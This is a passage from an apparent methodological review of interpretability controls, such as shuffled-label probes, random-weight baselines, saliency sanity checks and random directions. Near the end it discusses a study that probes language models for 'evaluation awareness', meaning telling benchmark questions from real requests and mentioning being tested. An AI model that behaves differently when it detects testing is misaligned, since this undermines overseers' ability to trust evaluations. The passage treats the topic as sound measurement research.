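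Hewitt and Liang contrasted their labels with earlier experiments by Zhang and colleagues, who gave random labels to individual examples to show that neural networks can fit pure noise. Those experiments could measure capacity because they scored the networks on the training data rather than on held-out examples.

A probe trained on shuffled labels is guaranteed to score at chance, with one exception. If a researcher shuffles a small dataset once and then splits it, the training labels carry some information about the test labels. With five positives and five negatives, holding out one positive leaves four positives and five negatives, so a probe that always predicts the more common training label gets the held-out example wrong. The same happens when a negative is held out, so the probe scores zero across all ten examples. This score is a result of the splitting procedure and isn't evidence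 about the network.

### Conclusions drawn from a forced score

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers*, trained linear probes on the layers of three vision transformers to recognize 1,000 image classes. For the control, Krishna Kumar shuffled the training labels and kept the real test labels. Test accuracy ranged from 0.02 to 0.20 percent across all layers and models, against a chance level of 0.1 percent. The paper cites this as evidence that the probes "do not exploit spurious correlations or structural artifacts".

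The control is still guaranteed to average chance accuracy when the test labels are real. If the classes are balanced, a shuffled training set is as probable as the same set with the class names exchanged. The probe is therefore equally likely to predict each of the 1,000 classes for any test image, so its accuracy averages 0.1 percent. The spread around that average is also about what guessing produces. The paper's probe accuracies are all multiples of 0.02 percent, which suggests 5,000 test images. If so, the control probes got between 1 and 10 images right, and guessing would average 5.

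The conclusion about spurious correlations doesn't follow. If most photographs of one dog breed had snow in them, a probe could recognize the breed by the snow. Shuffling breaks the labels' link to the snow just as thoroughly as their link to the dogs, so the control would score 0.1 percent whether or not the real probe relied on snow.

A control in *From Seeds to Semantics* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) has a similar problem. They study diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in steps. In the deterministic version they use, the initial noise fixes the final image, and they measure how well a probe can predict the image's class from the noise and the intermediate states. They shuffled the classes among individual examples and described this as a control task in Hewitt and Liang's sense. The probe's accuracy was 10.03 percent, where chance is 10 percent, and they concluded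 that their main results are not an artifact of memorization. The conclusion is correct because the main results come from held-out trajectories, where memorizing the training examples doesn't help. The control adds no support for it, since a probe that had memorized every training example would also have scored about 10 percent.

Another comparison in the same paper is more informative. Chen and colleagues took finished images of faces, added fresh noise to match each stage of generation, and trained the same type of probe to predict whether the face was smiling. At the start of generation, the probe scored 60.87 percent on the real states and 50.37 percent on the noised images. The second score was almost guaranteed, since an image at that stage is nearly pure noise. At intermediate stages, enough of the face is visible that the score on noised images rises and could have matched the score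 on the real states, but it stayed lower by up to 14.4 points.

In *Inferring continuous cognitive traits from limited neuroimaging data* (2026), a network predicts people's scores on a mental rotation test from brain scans. When the scores were shuffled, the training loss kept falling while the test loss moved toward chance. The paper concludes that its real result doesn't reflect memorization or spurious correlations, but the falling training loss is direct evidence that the network can memorize. The evidence against memorization is the network's success on new people with the real scores, which was known before anyone ran the control.

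*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, also uses the term loosely. It defines a control task as random labels assigned to inputs, omitting the rule that each word keeps its label, and takes high selectivity as a sign that the network encodes the property. A reader who follows this definition literally will compute selectivity as accuracy minus a constant.

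### What shuffling is good for

Yu and colleagues describe their own shuffle more modestly, as a test of whether held-out performance depends on the match between labels and activations rather than on label balance or the fitting procedure alone. A departure from chance is informative for that purpose, as it was with Ben-Ami and colleagues' shuffled score of 0.578.

What the researcher shuffles determines which faults the control can reveal. Zare (2026), in *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*, tested large networks pretrained on EEG, the electrical activity of the brain recorded from the scalp. One task was to distinguish 36 people with Alzheimer's disease from 23 with frontotemporal dementia, using 11,267 four-second windows. If windows from one person had ended up in both the training and the test data, a probe could have recognized the person and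 reproduced the diagnosis. Shuffling the windows individually would have hidden this leak, because each window would have received its own random diagnosis and the score would have stayed at 0.5. Zare instead shuffled the diagnoses among people and gave all of a person's windows the same one. This is Hewitt and Liang's design with people in place of words, so a leak would have pushed the score above 0.5. For a network called BIOT, the shuffled scores averaged 0.498, as expected when no person appears in both the training and the test data.

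Repeated shuffles also give a significance test. If the activations are unrelated to the diagnoses, the real labels are effectively one more random shuffle, so their score is equally likely to take any rank among the shuffled scores. The p-value uses the same formula as the test with rotated activations, but shuffling can change the score, so this test can reject the null hypothesis.

Zare applied it to another network, REVE, after averaging each person's windows into a single vector. The probe had an AUROC of 0.670. Over 100 shuffles, the control averaged 0.517 with a standard deviation of 0.106. The p-value was 0.099, or 10/101, so nine of the shuffles must have scored at least as high as the real labels. The gap of 0.153 between the two averages looks convincing on its own, but with 59 people, gaps that large arise fairly often by chance. Zare therefore writes that this control does not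 establish dependence on the labels at the usual 0.05 level.

The average of the shuffled scores was nearly fixed in advance, but their spread wasn't, so the evidence comes from the spread. On a seizure detection task, REVE scored 0.793 with the real labels and averaged 0.502 with shuffled ones, and the shuffled scores had a standard deviation of only 0.010. The gap of 0.291 was about twice as large as the gap on the dementia task, but it was 29 standard deviations, compared with 1.4 for dementia. Zare shuffled the labels of individual windows within each patient here, and neighboring windows resemble each other, so the true spread may well be larger than 0.010, though hardly large enough to account for the result. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) also divides by each control's own spread, because its controls differed more in spread than in average.

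Even a decisive permutation test doesn't show what a probe is responding to. Zare trained probes to tell which of two datasets a recording came from, one Western and one Korean. The probes achieved an AUROC of 1.000 with all five networks, while with shuffled labels the average was between 0.488 and 0.506. The datasets differ in population, hospital, equipment and mix of diagnoses, and the test can't show which of these differences the probes use. It rejects only the weak hypothesis that activations and labels are unrelated.

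### Controls built around position

A random-label control can fail when the labels follow a feature that recurs in the test data and that the probe might be exploiting. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, used position as this feature. They had two language models solve problems step by step, then took the activation at each generated token and inserted it into a run where the model had to answer immediately. If the model then answered correctly, they labeled the activation "recovering", and otherwise "failed". Across 25 tasks, linear probes predicted these labels on new questions with an average AUROC of 0.836 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.796 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

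Activations from early in the chain recover the answer more often than later ones. A probe could therefore score above chance by estimating how far into the chain an activation comes from. Mehrafarin and Konstas built two controls for this:

- The origin control gives all activations at the same position one random label. A probe can learn these labels if the activations reveal position. It scored 0.615 for LLaMA and 0.599 for Qwen.
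- The within-position control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, so that each position keeps its real success rate. A probe can beat chance only by predicting that rate. It scored 0.552 and 0.532.

Subtracting the within-position scores gives an average selectivity of 0.284 for LLaMA and 0.263 for Qwen, with positive values for all 50 combinations of task and model. Neither control was guaranteed to score near 0.5. If the success rate had varied enormously with position, the within-position control could have scored close to the real probe, which would have undermined the claim. The origin control did come that close once, on a task about causal judgments where Qwen's real probe scored 0.524 and its origin control 0.545.

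These results are good evidence against position as the main explanation, but weaker evidence against others. The within-position shuffle also randomizes which questions succeed, so it removes any effect of question difficulty along with the effect under study. A probe could therefore beat this control by distinguishing easy questions from hard ones, without detecting anything about the particular reasoning step. The control probes also reused the penalty chosen for the real labels, which may not suit the random ones and could have lowered the control scores somewhat.

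*Refit the Probe* (2026) uses a related shuffle on small networks that track a changing quantity through a sequence, such as whether the number of ones so far is odd. The experimenters gave each sequence the complete series of labels from another sequence. Only position can then help a probe predict the labels of new sequences, so the limit is the score from guessing by position alone. For a task with six possible states, that limit was 0.1771, slightly above the 0.1667 expected from blind guessing. The average control scores ranged from 0.1747 to 0.1788, while the real probe on a transformer scored 0.9383. No probe could have beaten the limit except by luck, so this control provides little information about capacity. It does provide the correct baseline, which an ordinary shuffle would have set too low.

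### Pimentel's objections and control functions

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agree that probes need baselines but object to control tasks. In English, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. In a control task it always has the same tag, so the task lacks the ambiguity that makes tagging hard. The best possible probe for it is a lookup table with no learned weights, which returns the tag each word had in training and guesses the most common tag for new words. Pimentel and colleagues also ask why a probe should be penalized for memorizing, given that memorization is a large part of knowing a language.

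The first point is correct: selectivity, the difference between the scores, does not measure how much tagging accuracy comes from context. But a control task doesn't need to resemble language to measure memorization. Because a lookup table solves the task, a probe that memorizes can score well on it and so fail the control. A word's usual tag may well be part of linguistic knowledge, but Hewitt and Liang's question is whether the network or the probe memorized it. If the probe learned the tag from the labeled training data, predicting it correctly is no evidence about the network.

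Their deeper objection concerns the purpose of probing. They define it as estimating mutual information, which is how much the activation R reduces uncertainty about the tag T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known. On average, a probe can only underestimate the information the activation carries about the tag, so a more accurate probe gives a better estimate. On this view, researchers should always use the best probe they can train, and there is no longer a distinction, as Hewitt and Liang draw it, between a network that encodes the structure and a probe that learns the task.

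In place of control tasks, Pimentel and colleagues propose control functions. A control function c takes the activation and discards part of its information, for example everything except the identity of the word. The quantity of interest is the gain,

G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R),

which is the extra information in the full activation. They estimated it for BERT, an early transformer language model, in eleven languages. The control replaced each activation with a fastText vector, a standard embedding that is the same for a word in every sentence. For English parts of speech, 0.23 bits of uncertainty remained with BERT and 0.39 with fastText, a gain of 0.16 bits, or 4.4 percent of the original 3.61. BERT came out ahead in only five of the eleven languages. When the task was to label the grammatical relation between two words, it came out ahead in all of them, by at most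 about 12 percent.

Unlike selectivity, this control measures how much the activations offer beyond word identity, but Pimentel and colleagues themselves point out a problem with it. Processing can't add information, so BERT's activations can't contain more about grammar than the sentence does. They also contain no less, as long as BERT never gives two words in different contexts exactly the same vector, because one could then in principle recover the sentence from the vector. With perfect probes, the gain would therefore equal the information that the sentence adds to the word, which is a property of the language. Every network that keeps its inputs distinct would get the same value, almost certainly including one with random weights, so a perfectly measured gain couldn't support a claim about a particular network.

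The measured gains do differ between networks because real probes are imperfect. In six languages the estimated gain was negative, which is impossible for the true gain. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to limited training data. They conclude that researchers should study how easily information can be extracted, but they don't define ease of extraction. This conclusion largely supports Hewitt and Liang's approach, because if ease of extraction is the interesting question, the probe's limits are part of it, and it makes sense to ask how much a given type of probe can memorize.

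Two other papers define ease of extraction more precisely. *Conditional probing* (2021) measures usable information, which is what the best probe in a chosen family can extract, and compares the activations with a baseline using the same family. The paper points out that Pimentel and colleagues' procedure already does this, since it trains one probe on the activations and another on the control. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) counts the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations. The count reflects both the probe's complexity and its errors, so memorizing thousands of arbitrary tags takes many bits even when it succeeds. The paper applies this measure to Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech control and argues that, unlike selectivity, it doesn't require carefully chosen probe settings.

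The choice between control tasks and control functions may also matter less than it seems from the dispute. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues, from theory and experiments, that controlling the labels and controlling the activations are equivalent if the control is randomized.

Pimentel and colleagues also dispute one of Hewitt and Liang's examples. The less selective probe often mistook singular proper nouns ending in "s", such as "Operations" in a company name, for plurals, while the linear probe did so less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the larger probe combined separate cues for "plural" and "proper noun" that the model being probed may not combine. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the more accurate probe misleads less often overall. This reply is weak for this task, where the probes' accuracies were 97.3 and 97.2 percent. It is stronger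 for dependency edges, where the hidden layer added 3.3 points.

### Properties of whole sentences

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, notes that control tasks suit properties of words but that it is less clear how to apply them to properties of sentences. The forced-chance argument explains why. Words recur, so a probe can memorize a word's label in training and reuse it on the test text. Because full sentences rarely recur, giving each one a random label amounts to shuffling individual examples, and every probe scores at chance on held-out data.

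One option is to assign random labels to something else that recurs. If an experimenter writes 2,000 sentences from 40 templates, each template can get a random label, and a probe that identifies templates will score above chance on new sentences from those templates. Mehrafarin and Konstas's positions and Zare's patients serve the same purpose. This control tests only the shortcut that the researcher suspected in advance.

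If nothing recurs, a good score on new sentences rules out memorization of individual examples, but a surface feature, such as length or vocabulary, may still correlate with the property. *Excess Separability* has this problem because it compares a set of test items that a model may have seen with a set that it hasn't. It requires both a randomized-label task and the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences between the two sets. The surface classifier is the more demanding control because it can match the probe, which would undermine the claim.

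## Baselines from networks with random weights

A random-network baseline changes the network itself, whereas control tasks and shuffled labels change only what a probe has to learn. The researcher replaces some or all of the trained weights with random numbers, keeps the architecture, inputs and labels the same, and repeats the analysis. If training taught the network to represent a property, the score should be lower without that training. Often it is barely lower, because the activations of a random network still preserve much of the information in the input. The control can therefore fail, but a failure is hard to interpret.

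### Which weights to randomize

The name covers several different controls:

| What the researcher randomizes | What remains from training | Question |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, including the embeddings | Nothing | Does the score require any training? |
| Everything except the embeddings | The word vectors | Do the trained layers add anything to the trained embeddings? |
| One block | All other weights | Does the score depend on what this block learned? |
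| Blocks from the output downward | The lower layers | How deep does the dependence on trained weights go? |
| Nothing, but uses a partly trained checkpoint | Whatever the network had learned by then | When in training did the score rise? |
| The embedding of every token, drawn anew at each occurrence | All later weights | Does the score depend on which tokens are in the text? |

Some comparisons in these designs must give the same result for the trained and randomized networks, so they test whether the experiment is set up correctly. If the researcher keeps the trained embeddings, layer 0 is identical in both networks. Similarly, randomizing only block 8 can't change anything before block 8.

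The size of the random weights matters too, particularly in transformers, where each block adds its output to the residual stream. If the weights are small, probing the final state mostly repeats probing the embedding. Suppose an embedding has length 10 and each of 12 random blocks adds a vector in an unrelated direction. If these vectors have length 1, the final state still has a cosine of about 0.94 with the embedding. If they have length 10, the cosine falls to 0.28.

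Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested random weights at two scales in the Pythia language models. For one version, they drew each weight matrix from a normal distribution with the trained matrix's mean and variance. For the other, they used the published weights from before the first training step. On several measures, the first version resembled the trained networks more closely than the second did. Heap and colleagues suspect that the size of the weights explains this.

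Scale can also affect the probe's score. If the random network has smaller activations, its probe needs larger weights, which L2 regularization penalizes more. The baseline may then score lower for a reason unrelated to what the trained network learned, unless the researcher rescales the activations or tunes the penalty separately for each network.

### How the input gets through random layers

A square matrix of random numbers almost surely has an inverse. If a random layer only multiplied its input by such a matrix, an unpenalized linear probe with a unique optimum would therefore do equally well on the layer's input and output.

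Real layers also apply nonlinear functions, which can destroy information. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, so a unit that receives −3 outputs 0. But a unit with the opposite weight outputs 3, and a probe can recover −3 by subtracting the second output from the first. A wide random layer contains many partly opposed units, so it may lose little information. In a transformer, the residual stream also carries the embedding past each block.

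Random layers can even make some information easier to read. *What you can cram into a single vector* (2018) tested sentence encoders built from LSTMs, networks that read a sentence word by word and update their activation at each step. An untrained encoder did very well on the paper's probing tasks. The paper attributes this to the encoder's pretrained input word vectors and to the random matrix it applied at every step, which roughly encodes position. A word from three steps ago has passed through the matrix three times, so it leaves a different trace than the same word from one step ago.

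A random network can score about as well as a trained one for two reasons. The property may have been in the input and survived the random layers, in which case the score is accurate but has little to do with training. Or the metric may be insensitive to what training changes, so it would be high for almost any network. Running the same analysis on the input alone helps distinguish the two cases, as does finding another metric that differs between the networks.

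### Untrained sentence encoders

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, showed how much the comparison between trained and untrained networks depends on the probe. They trained LSTMs on several tasks, including language modeling and translation, and compared them with untrained LSTMs of the same design. Their probes had one hidden layer of 1,000 units and predicted either 45 parts of speech or 1,327 supertags, which are fine-grained grammatical categories that describe how a word combines with its neighbors.

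They also varied how much labeled text the probe received. The table gives accuracy in percent for the first layer of an untrained LSTM, the better layer of a language model trained on 63 million sentences, and a lookup table that assigns each word its most common tag.

| Task | Share of probe data | Lookup table | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 100% | 89.9 | 93.7 | 96.9 |
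| Part of speech | 10% | 88.6 | 90.5 | 96.1 |
| Part of speech | 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |
| Supertags | 100% | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.1 |
| Supertags | 10% | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 |
| Supertags | 1% | 62.3 | 60.9 | 83.9 |

When the probe is trained on all the data, training the network appears to add only 3.2 points on parts of speech. When the probe gets 1 percent of the data, the apparent gain is 20.3 points, though neither network has changed. This fits Pimentel and colleagues' argument that a perfect probe would find the same information in almost any network that keeps its inputs distinct. With more data, the probe can learn more of the task itself, and the trained network's advantage shrinks. The gap between a trained and a random network therefore means little unless it is reported with the amount of probe data.

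Zhang and Bowman suspected that their probes memorized which tags went with which combinations of neighboring words. To test this, they trained probes to identify a word a few positions away from the current one. Probes on the untrained LSTMs did better than probes on any trained LSTM, which supports their explanation of the untrained network's high tagging score. The result also makes the trained network's advantage in tagging more convincing, because a better record of the neighboring words can't explain it.

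Earlier work had found that the first layer of a translation model predicts parts of speech better than the second. Zhang and Bowman found the same order in the untrained network, at 93.7 against 90.5 percent, so the difference may come from stacking LSTM layers rather than from learning to translate.

Some trained networks scored below the untrained one. Autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their input sentence, reached at most 93.1 percent on part-of-speech tagging when the probe used all its training data. A metric insensitive to learning would not have dropped, so this training seems to have made the tags harder to extract.

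### Three probing tests against 100 random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies its significance test to this baseline, comparing one trained network with 100 randomized copies in each of three probing experiments. The p-value is below 0.05 only if at most four of the random networks score as high as the trained one.

In the first experiment, linear probes used BERT's activations, averaged over the tokens, to predict whether a film review was positive or negative. The experiment used 1,000 sentences, and each probe was scored on sentences it had not been trained on. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT did far better than random guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on the fully randomized networks.

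Averaging probably helped the random networks. A random embedding table still gives the word "awful" the same vector every time, so the average retains some information about which words occurred, and that is often enough to guess a reviewer's opinion. If so, the information was already in the input. But failing to reject the null hypothesis doesn't prove that training added nothing. The trained network's lead over the random ones grew in the later layers, and a larger experiment might find a difference there.

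The part-of-speech probes used activations for individual tokens from 500 sentences. Only BERT's middle layers scored significantly above the random networks, and the effects were much smaller than when measured against a baseline that always guesses the most common tag. According to the paper, this does not show that the other layers lack grammatical information. Much of that information is available from the token embeddings and remains after passing through random layers, so what matters is how much the trained network adds.

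In the third experiment, the experimenters used Pythia-160m to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. This time they randomized the transformer blocks and kept the trained embeddings. R² was about 0.45 at layer 0, where the trained and random networks are identical, and in the random networks it fell to about 0.38 after the last block. The gap between the trained network and the random ones grew with depth, reaching about 25 standard deviations by the final layers.

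The paper concludes that the model learns to encode space beyond the geometry of its embeddings. The gap between the trained and random networks isn't enough to show this. A network that passed its embeddings along unchanged would keep an R² of 0.45 and would also beat the random blocks, because the random blocks lose information. Training clearly affected the result, but showing that the later layers add spatial information requires comparing them with layer 0.

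Comparison with fully randomized networks can still produce false alarms when a researcher runs many tests, although *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that it removes false discoveries of this kind by design. If each test has a 5 percent error rate, a researcher who tests 12 layers of a random network should expect 0.6 false alarms on average. This is the same multiple comparisons problem that the original dead salmon study illustrated.

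### Saliency maps that survive randomization

In image classification, researchers have used random weights to test explanation methods. A saliency map scores each pixel by its importance to the network's answer. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if the pixel changed slightly. If a method produces the same map for a trained network and a random one, the map can't be used to find faults in what the trained network learned.

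In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) randomized the weights of the image classifier Inception v3 block by block, starting at the output, and compared the saliency maps before and after. Plain gradient maps changed, as did maps from GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero as it works back through the network, gave almost the same map even when every weight was random. Adebayo and colleagues compare its maps to the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a network.

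For methods that multiply the gradient by the pixel's value, the result depended on how similarity was measured. The outline of a bird remained visible after many blocks were randomized, and the maps' absolute values stayed correlated with the originals. When the comparison kept the signs, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Part of the visual match is guaranteed because a pixel with the value 0 gets a score of 0 whatever the gradient is, so on images of handwritten digits the black background stays blank for every network. Random gradients mostly scramble the signs inside the digit, and taking absolute values hides that.

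*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) objects that the choice of images can also make the maps from random and trained networks match. In an image containing only a digit, a random network may respond to the digit because nothing else is there, while a trained network responds to it because the digit determines the label. Their maps would then agree even if the method were sensitive to the weights.

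They designed tasks in which the maps for trained and random networks should differ. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. In another, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided Backpropagation now gave visibly different maps for trained and random networks, and the trained network's map highlighted the relevant photograph. The evidence is mostly example images, but they are enough to refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation never responds to what a network has learned. They don't show that the method is reliable on ordinary photographs.

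Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, attack the test from the other side, by showing that a worthless method can pass it. Adebayo and colleagues' measures included SSIM, which compares two images patch by patch. One factor in it is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two patches, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If a method ignores the network and draws fresh random noise each time, the expected covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero. The maps look completely different before and after randomization, so the method gets an excellent score. That result is a forced null.

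Binder and colleagues also explain why a good method may score badly. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the output can't depend on it, whatever the weights above them, so an accurate map leaves the grass blank before and after the upper layers are randomized. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose two groups contain the same number of activations, and every activation in one is at least ten times as large as any in the other. When the strong group's contribution to a randomly weighted unit is positive, the weak group's contribution exceeds it with probability at most about 3 percent.

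Skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, further reduce the effect of randomization. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of ResNet-34, an image classifier with skip connections, its scores for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the originals. The explanation also barely changed, which was correct because the network's behavior had barely changed.

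In another experiment, Binder and colleagues blurred the regions that each method rated most important and measured how much the network's prediction worsened. Guided Backpropagation did better than plain gradients, reversing their order in the randomization test. They acknowledge that this standard is imperfect because blurred images are unusual inputs. They recommend using randomization only to check whether the weights affect a map at all, and never to rank the methods that pass. They also cite *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), which found that the same method can perform very differently when the model and task change.

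### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Researchers often judge a sparse autoencoder (SAE) by whether people or language models can explain its dictionary entries. Heap and colleagues tested whether such explanations depend on the underlying model being trained. They trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomized versions of each. For 100 entries per SAE, a language model read texts that activated the entry and wrote an explanation. A judge model was then given the explanation and texts with marked tokens, and decided which marked tokens had activated the entry. The score is the judge's AUROC.

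For the largest model, the trained version's scores overlapped with those of the randomized versions, including the one with random embeddings, in which no part of the network had learned any language. The scores differed more for the smallest models. Heap and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment on a one-layer transformer in which explanation scores did distinguish trained from random weights.

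The paper also included a control that destroyed more of the input. It kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred, so "river" had no consistent vector. The explanation score fell to near chance, so the metric can drop, and it evidently responds to token identity. An ordinary random network preserves that identity, and an entry that is active only on "river" is easy to explain.

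Heap and colleagues use a short calculation to show why an SAE can find such entries in an untrained network. Suppose an embedding x is a sum of a few directions from a large set, so that x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The directions change, but the same few entries of z are active, so the result is just as sparse. In their simulations, random layers with a nonlinearity sometimes made the data even easier to describe sparsely. They leave open whether preserving or creating sparsity matters more in random transformers.

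The trained and random networks did differ in how many distinct tokens activate an entry, which Heap and colleagues measured with entropy. Entropy is 0 bits for an entry that responds to one token and 3 bits for an entry that responds equally to eight. In the trained network it rose with depth, as we would expect if later layers represent more abstract features. In the random networks it stayed lower, and the entries didn't become more complex with depth. Both explanations of a failed baseline are partly correct here. The random networks contain features that are easy to explain because they come from the text. The explanation score also misses a change that training makes, because a feature that responds to one word can score as well as one that responds to an idea.

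Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of eight evaluations for SAEs, likewise note that automated explanation scores often struggle to distinguish one SAE design from another. Their benchmark also includes a metric for which a random network can't serve as a baseline. "Loss recovered" replaces the network's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and computes

(H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀).

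H_orig is the network's normal error in predicting the next token, H* is its error when the reconstruction replaces the activations, and H₀ is its error when zeros replace them. A random network predicts very badly in all three cases, so the denominator no longer measures any useful contribution from the activations, and the ratio has no clear meaning. Heap and colleagues therefore interpret this score only for trained networks.

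### Causal alignments with random networks

In causal abstraction, researchers intervene on a network to test whether it implements a proposed algorithm. An alignment search maps the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. The researchers run the network on two inputs, use the map to transfer the value of one variable from the second run into the first, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which it does.

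*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports accuracies above 80 percent for networks with random weights when the map could be nonlinear. It also reports near-perfect maps for randomly initialized Pythia models on indirect object identification. In this task, the model should complete a sentence such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a bag to" with "Anna".

A random network's activations contain the names, as expected, because the names are in the input. But the claim being tested is that the network carries out a particular algorithm, and there is no reason to believe that a network with random weights does. A flexible map can perform the algorithm's computation itself, both when it reads the variables out of an activation and when it writes the altered activation back. More complex maps can reach higher accuracy, and with a complex enough map, high accuracy is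 nearly guaranteed for any network and any algorithm.

Restricting the map to linear functions makes the test harder to pass, but assumes that the network stores the variables linearly. If it doesn't, the researcher may reject a correct algorithm. This is the dilemma in the paper's title. A random-network baseline can show when a type of map is too flexible for its accuracy to count as evidence, but it can't resolve the dilemma.

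### What a trained network's lead leaves open

If a trained network scores clearly higher than suitable random ones, training probably affected the score, though perhaps indirectly. A language model that learns which words appear together will place the names of French towns near one another, since they occur in similar texts. A probe can then predict latitude from these clusters, even if the model never learned anything that works like a map.

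The network may also not use the property that the probe detects. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work by Ravichander and co-authors showing that probes can detect features that a network inherits from its embeddings and never uses for its task. Probes can also detect unused features that appear during training. Comparing the probe's score with a random network's doesn't show whether the network uses the property, because neither score depends on what the later layers do with the activation.

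To test whether a network uses the information in an activation, a researcher has to change the activation and see whether the output changes. One proposed method, amnesic probing, does this by removing the information that a probe relies on. The test can mislead if the network has another way to produce the same output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example in which a network copies a yes-or-no input X to two units, A and B, and answers yes if either unit is on. Setting either unit to zero doesn't change the answer, because the other still carries the input. A researcher who removed only A would conclude that the network doesn't use it, although A alone is enough to produce every correct answer.

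## Random directions and random dictionaries

Randomizing a network's weights changes everything the network computes. A control that takes less compute leaves the network unchanged and randomizes the tool the researcher applies to it, such as the direction a probe reads or part of an SAE's dictionary.

### Random probes average exactly 0.5

Suppose a trained probe with direction v has an AUROC of 0.8. A researcher replaces v with a random direction, gets about 0.5, and concludes that the trained direction is special.

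The average of 0.5 is forced, as it was for an old probe applied to rotated activations. Reversing a direction reverses its ranking, so

AUROC(v) + AUROC(−v) = 1.

A random draw is equally likely to produce either direction. The argument holds for any random directions whose distribution is symmetric around zero, including ones sampled to match the activations' covariance.

Single draws still vary, and only the size of that variation carries information. Let δ be the difference between the mean activations of the two classes, and let Σ be the covariance within each class. Along a random direction of length 1 in d dimensions, the class means differ by about z‖δ‖/√d, where z is a standard normal number. The variance within a class is about tr(Σ)/d, where tr(Σ) is the total variance summed over all units. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation cancels d:

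separation ≈ z‖δ‖ / √tr(Σ).

If the scores are roughly normal, the AUROC is Φ(separation/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For small separations this gives

standard deviation of the AUROC ≈ 0.28 × ‖δ‖ / √tr(Σ).

The approximation works when the variance is spread over many directions and the ratio is well below 1.

For example, take 4,096 units with a variance of 1 each and class means that are 4 apart. The best probe has an AUROC of 0.998. The square root of the total variance is 64, so random probes have a standard deviation of only 0.28 × 4/64, or about 0.018. They miss the signal because a random direction is nearly orthogonal to δ. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has an average absolute value of about 0.012. (Its root mean square is the 0.016 used earlier.)

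If the activations contained no information about the label, every direction would have a true AUROC of 0.5. A test set of 100 positives and 100 negatives adds sampling noise with a standard deviation of about 0.041, so the control's results would be hard to distinguish from those for a network that represents the property almost perfectly.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, ran this check on probes that distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary user requests. At the best layer, the probes had an AUROC above 0.7 in all six models. Random directions stayed close to 0.5 at every layer over ten seeds, with 200 test prompts each. Heidari and colleagues conclude that the separation is specific to evaluation awareness. The narrow spread suggests that most directions don't separate the two kinds of prompt. But a probe that responded only to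 the writing style of benchmark questions would also have outperformed the random directions.

The same paper uses random directions in another test, whose result isn't fixed by construction. The test measures how well the probe's score for a prompt predicts how openly the model's output mentions being tested, using the absolute value of a rank correlation. Reversing a direction doesn't change this value, so opposite draws can't cancel out. In four of the six models, the highest value for random directions exceeded the highest for the trained probe. This counts against the idea that the probe predicts what the model writes about being tested.

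### Matching a random direction to an intervention

In an intervention, the experimenter modifies an activation x and measures how the output changes. Steering replaces x with x + αv, which moves the activation a distance α along the unit vector v. Erasing replaces x with x − (v·x)v, which removes the component of x along v. Experimenters often measure the change in output with the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities before and after the intervention, which is zero if the probabilities stay the same.

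The symmetry argument doesn't determine these results, because erasing v and erasing −v are the same edit and a KL divergence is never negative. However, an isotropic direction, one that is equally likely to point anywhere, is usually still a weak control. Suppose that 90 percent of the variance in a 4,096-unit layer lies in 40 directions. On average, only 40/4,096 of an isotropic direction's squared length, or about 1 percent, lies in the space they span. If later layers respond mainly to the kinds of variation that normally occur, pushing activations along such a direction will have little effect. Erasing it will also have little effect, since this typically removes a component only 1/64 as long as the activation. Many directions taken from real activations would have larger effects than this control, whatever they represent.

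Closer matching rules out more alternative explanations:

| Control direction | How the researcher makes it | What beating it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic, matched for norm | Draw independent normal numbers and rescale to the same length | Any push of this size has the effect |
| Covariance-matched | Draw from a normal distribution with the activations' covariance, then rescale | Any push along the usual directions of variation has the effect |
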